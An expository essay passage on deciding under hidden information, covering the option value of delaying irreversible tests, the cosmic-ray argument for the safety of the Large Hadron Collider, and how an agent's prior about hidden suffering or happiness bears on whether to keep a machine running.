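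A test may also destroy what it was meant to reveal. Suppose a museum owns a sealed jar that has a 30 per cent chance of containing a papyrus worth £100,000, which would crumble as soon as air reached it. Opening the jar now would give archaeologists £5,000 worth of information about how people made such jars. If the museum had to open it now or never, it should open it. But if there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will soon invent a scanner that can read the papyrus through the clay, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.3 × £100,000, or £15,000, and the museum can still open the jar later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and better information may arrive, keeping the option open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

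Some dangerous tests have already happened in nature. Before the Large Hadron Collider at CERN started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create tiny black holes that could swallow the Earth. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been producing collisions of at least that energy for billions of years. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made by a collider could be slow enough to stay. So they also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast black holes and have survived. Their survival gave strong evidence, before the collider ran, against the refinement that people feared, though it did not show that physics has no hidden refinements.

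### Caring about what the hidden level contains

An agent that cares only about coarse outcomes, such as whether a lamp is on, can ignore idle refinements. It has a reason to look for other refinements only if they might affect those outcomes. If its coarse description is informationally closed, it loses nothing by leaving out the detail, even if it knows the detail exists.

Chalmers's account of ordinary beliefs does not much help an agent that cares whether anyone is suffering at the hidden level. Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, argues that even if roles settle whether there are trains in a simulation, they do not settle whether the passengers feel anything. Something is a train because of what anyone could observe it doing, but whether a state is fear or joy depends partly on its relations to other mental states, which outsiders cannot observe. A brain in a vat could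 therefore be right that its train is arriving and wrong that anyone else is on board. Helton adds that this would undermine much of what it believes about politics, religion, art and history, which depend on what people think and feel. Chalmers does not claim that his argument establishes that other minds exist.

The right action for such an agent can depend on its prior. Suppose a machine earns £1,000 a year, and the agent assigns probability p to the hypothesis that there are people beneath its workings who suffer while it runs. If the agent considers a year of their suffering as bad as losing £1 billion, it should switch the machine off when p is more than one in a million. Someone who starts with p at two in a million and someone who starts with p at one in two million will disagree about whether to run the machine, and if the people leave no observable trace, no experiment can resolve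 the disagreement.

The agent also has to consider the opposite possibility, that the machine supports people who enjoy their lives and would cease to exist if it stopped. The evidence cannot favour either group. If the agent gives both the same probability and counts the happiness of one as equal to the suffering of the other, the two cancel out, and the agent should keep the machine running for the £1,000. An agent that obeyed the monotonicity principle would count only the happy people, because it could never prefer that a program not run.
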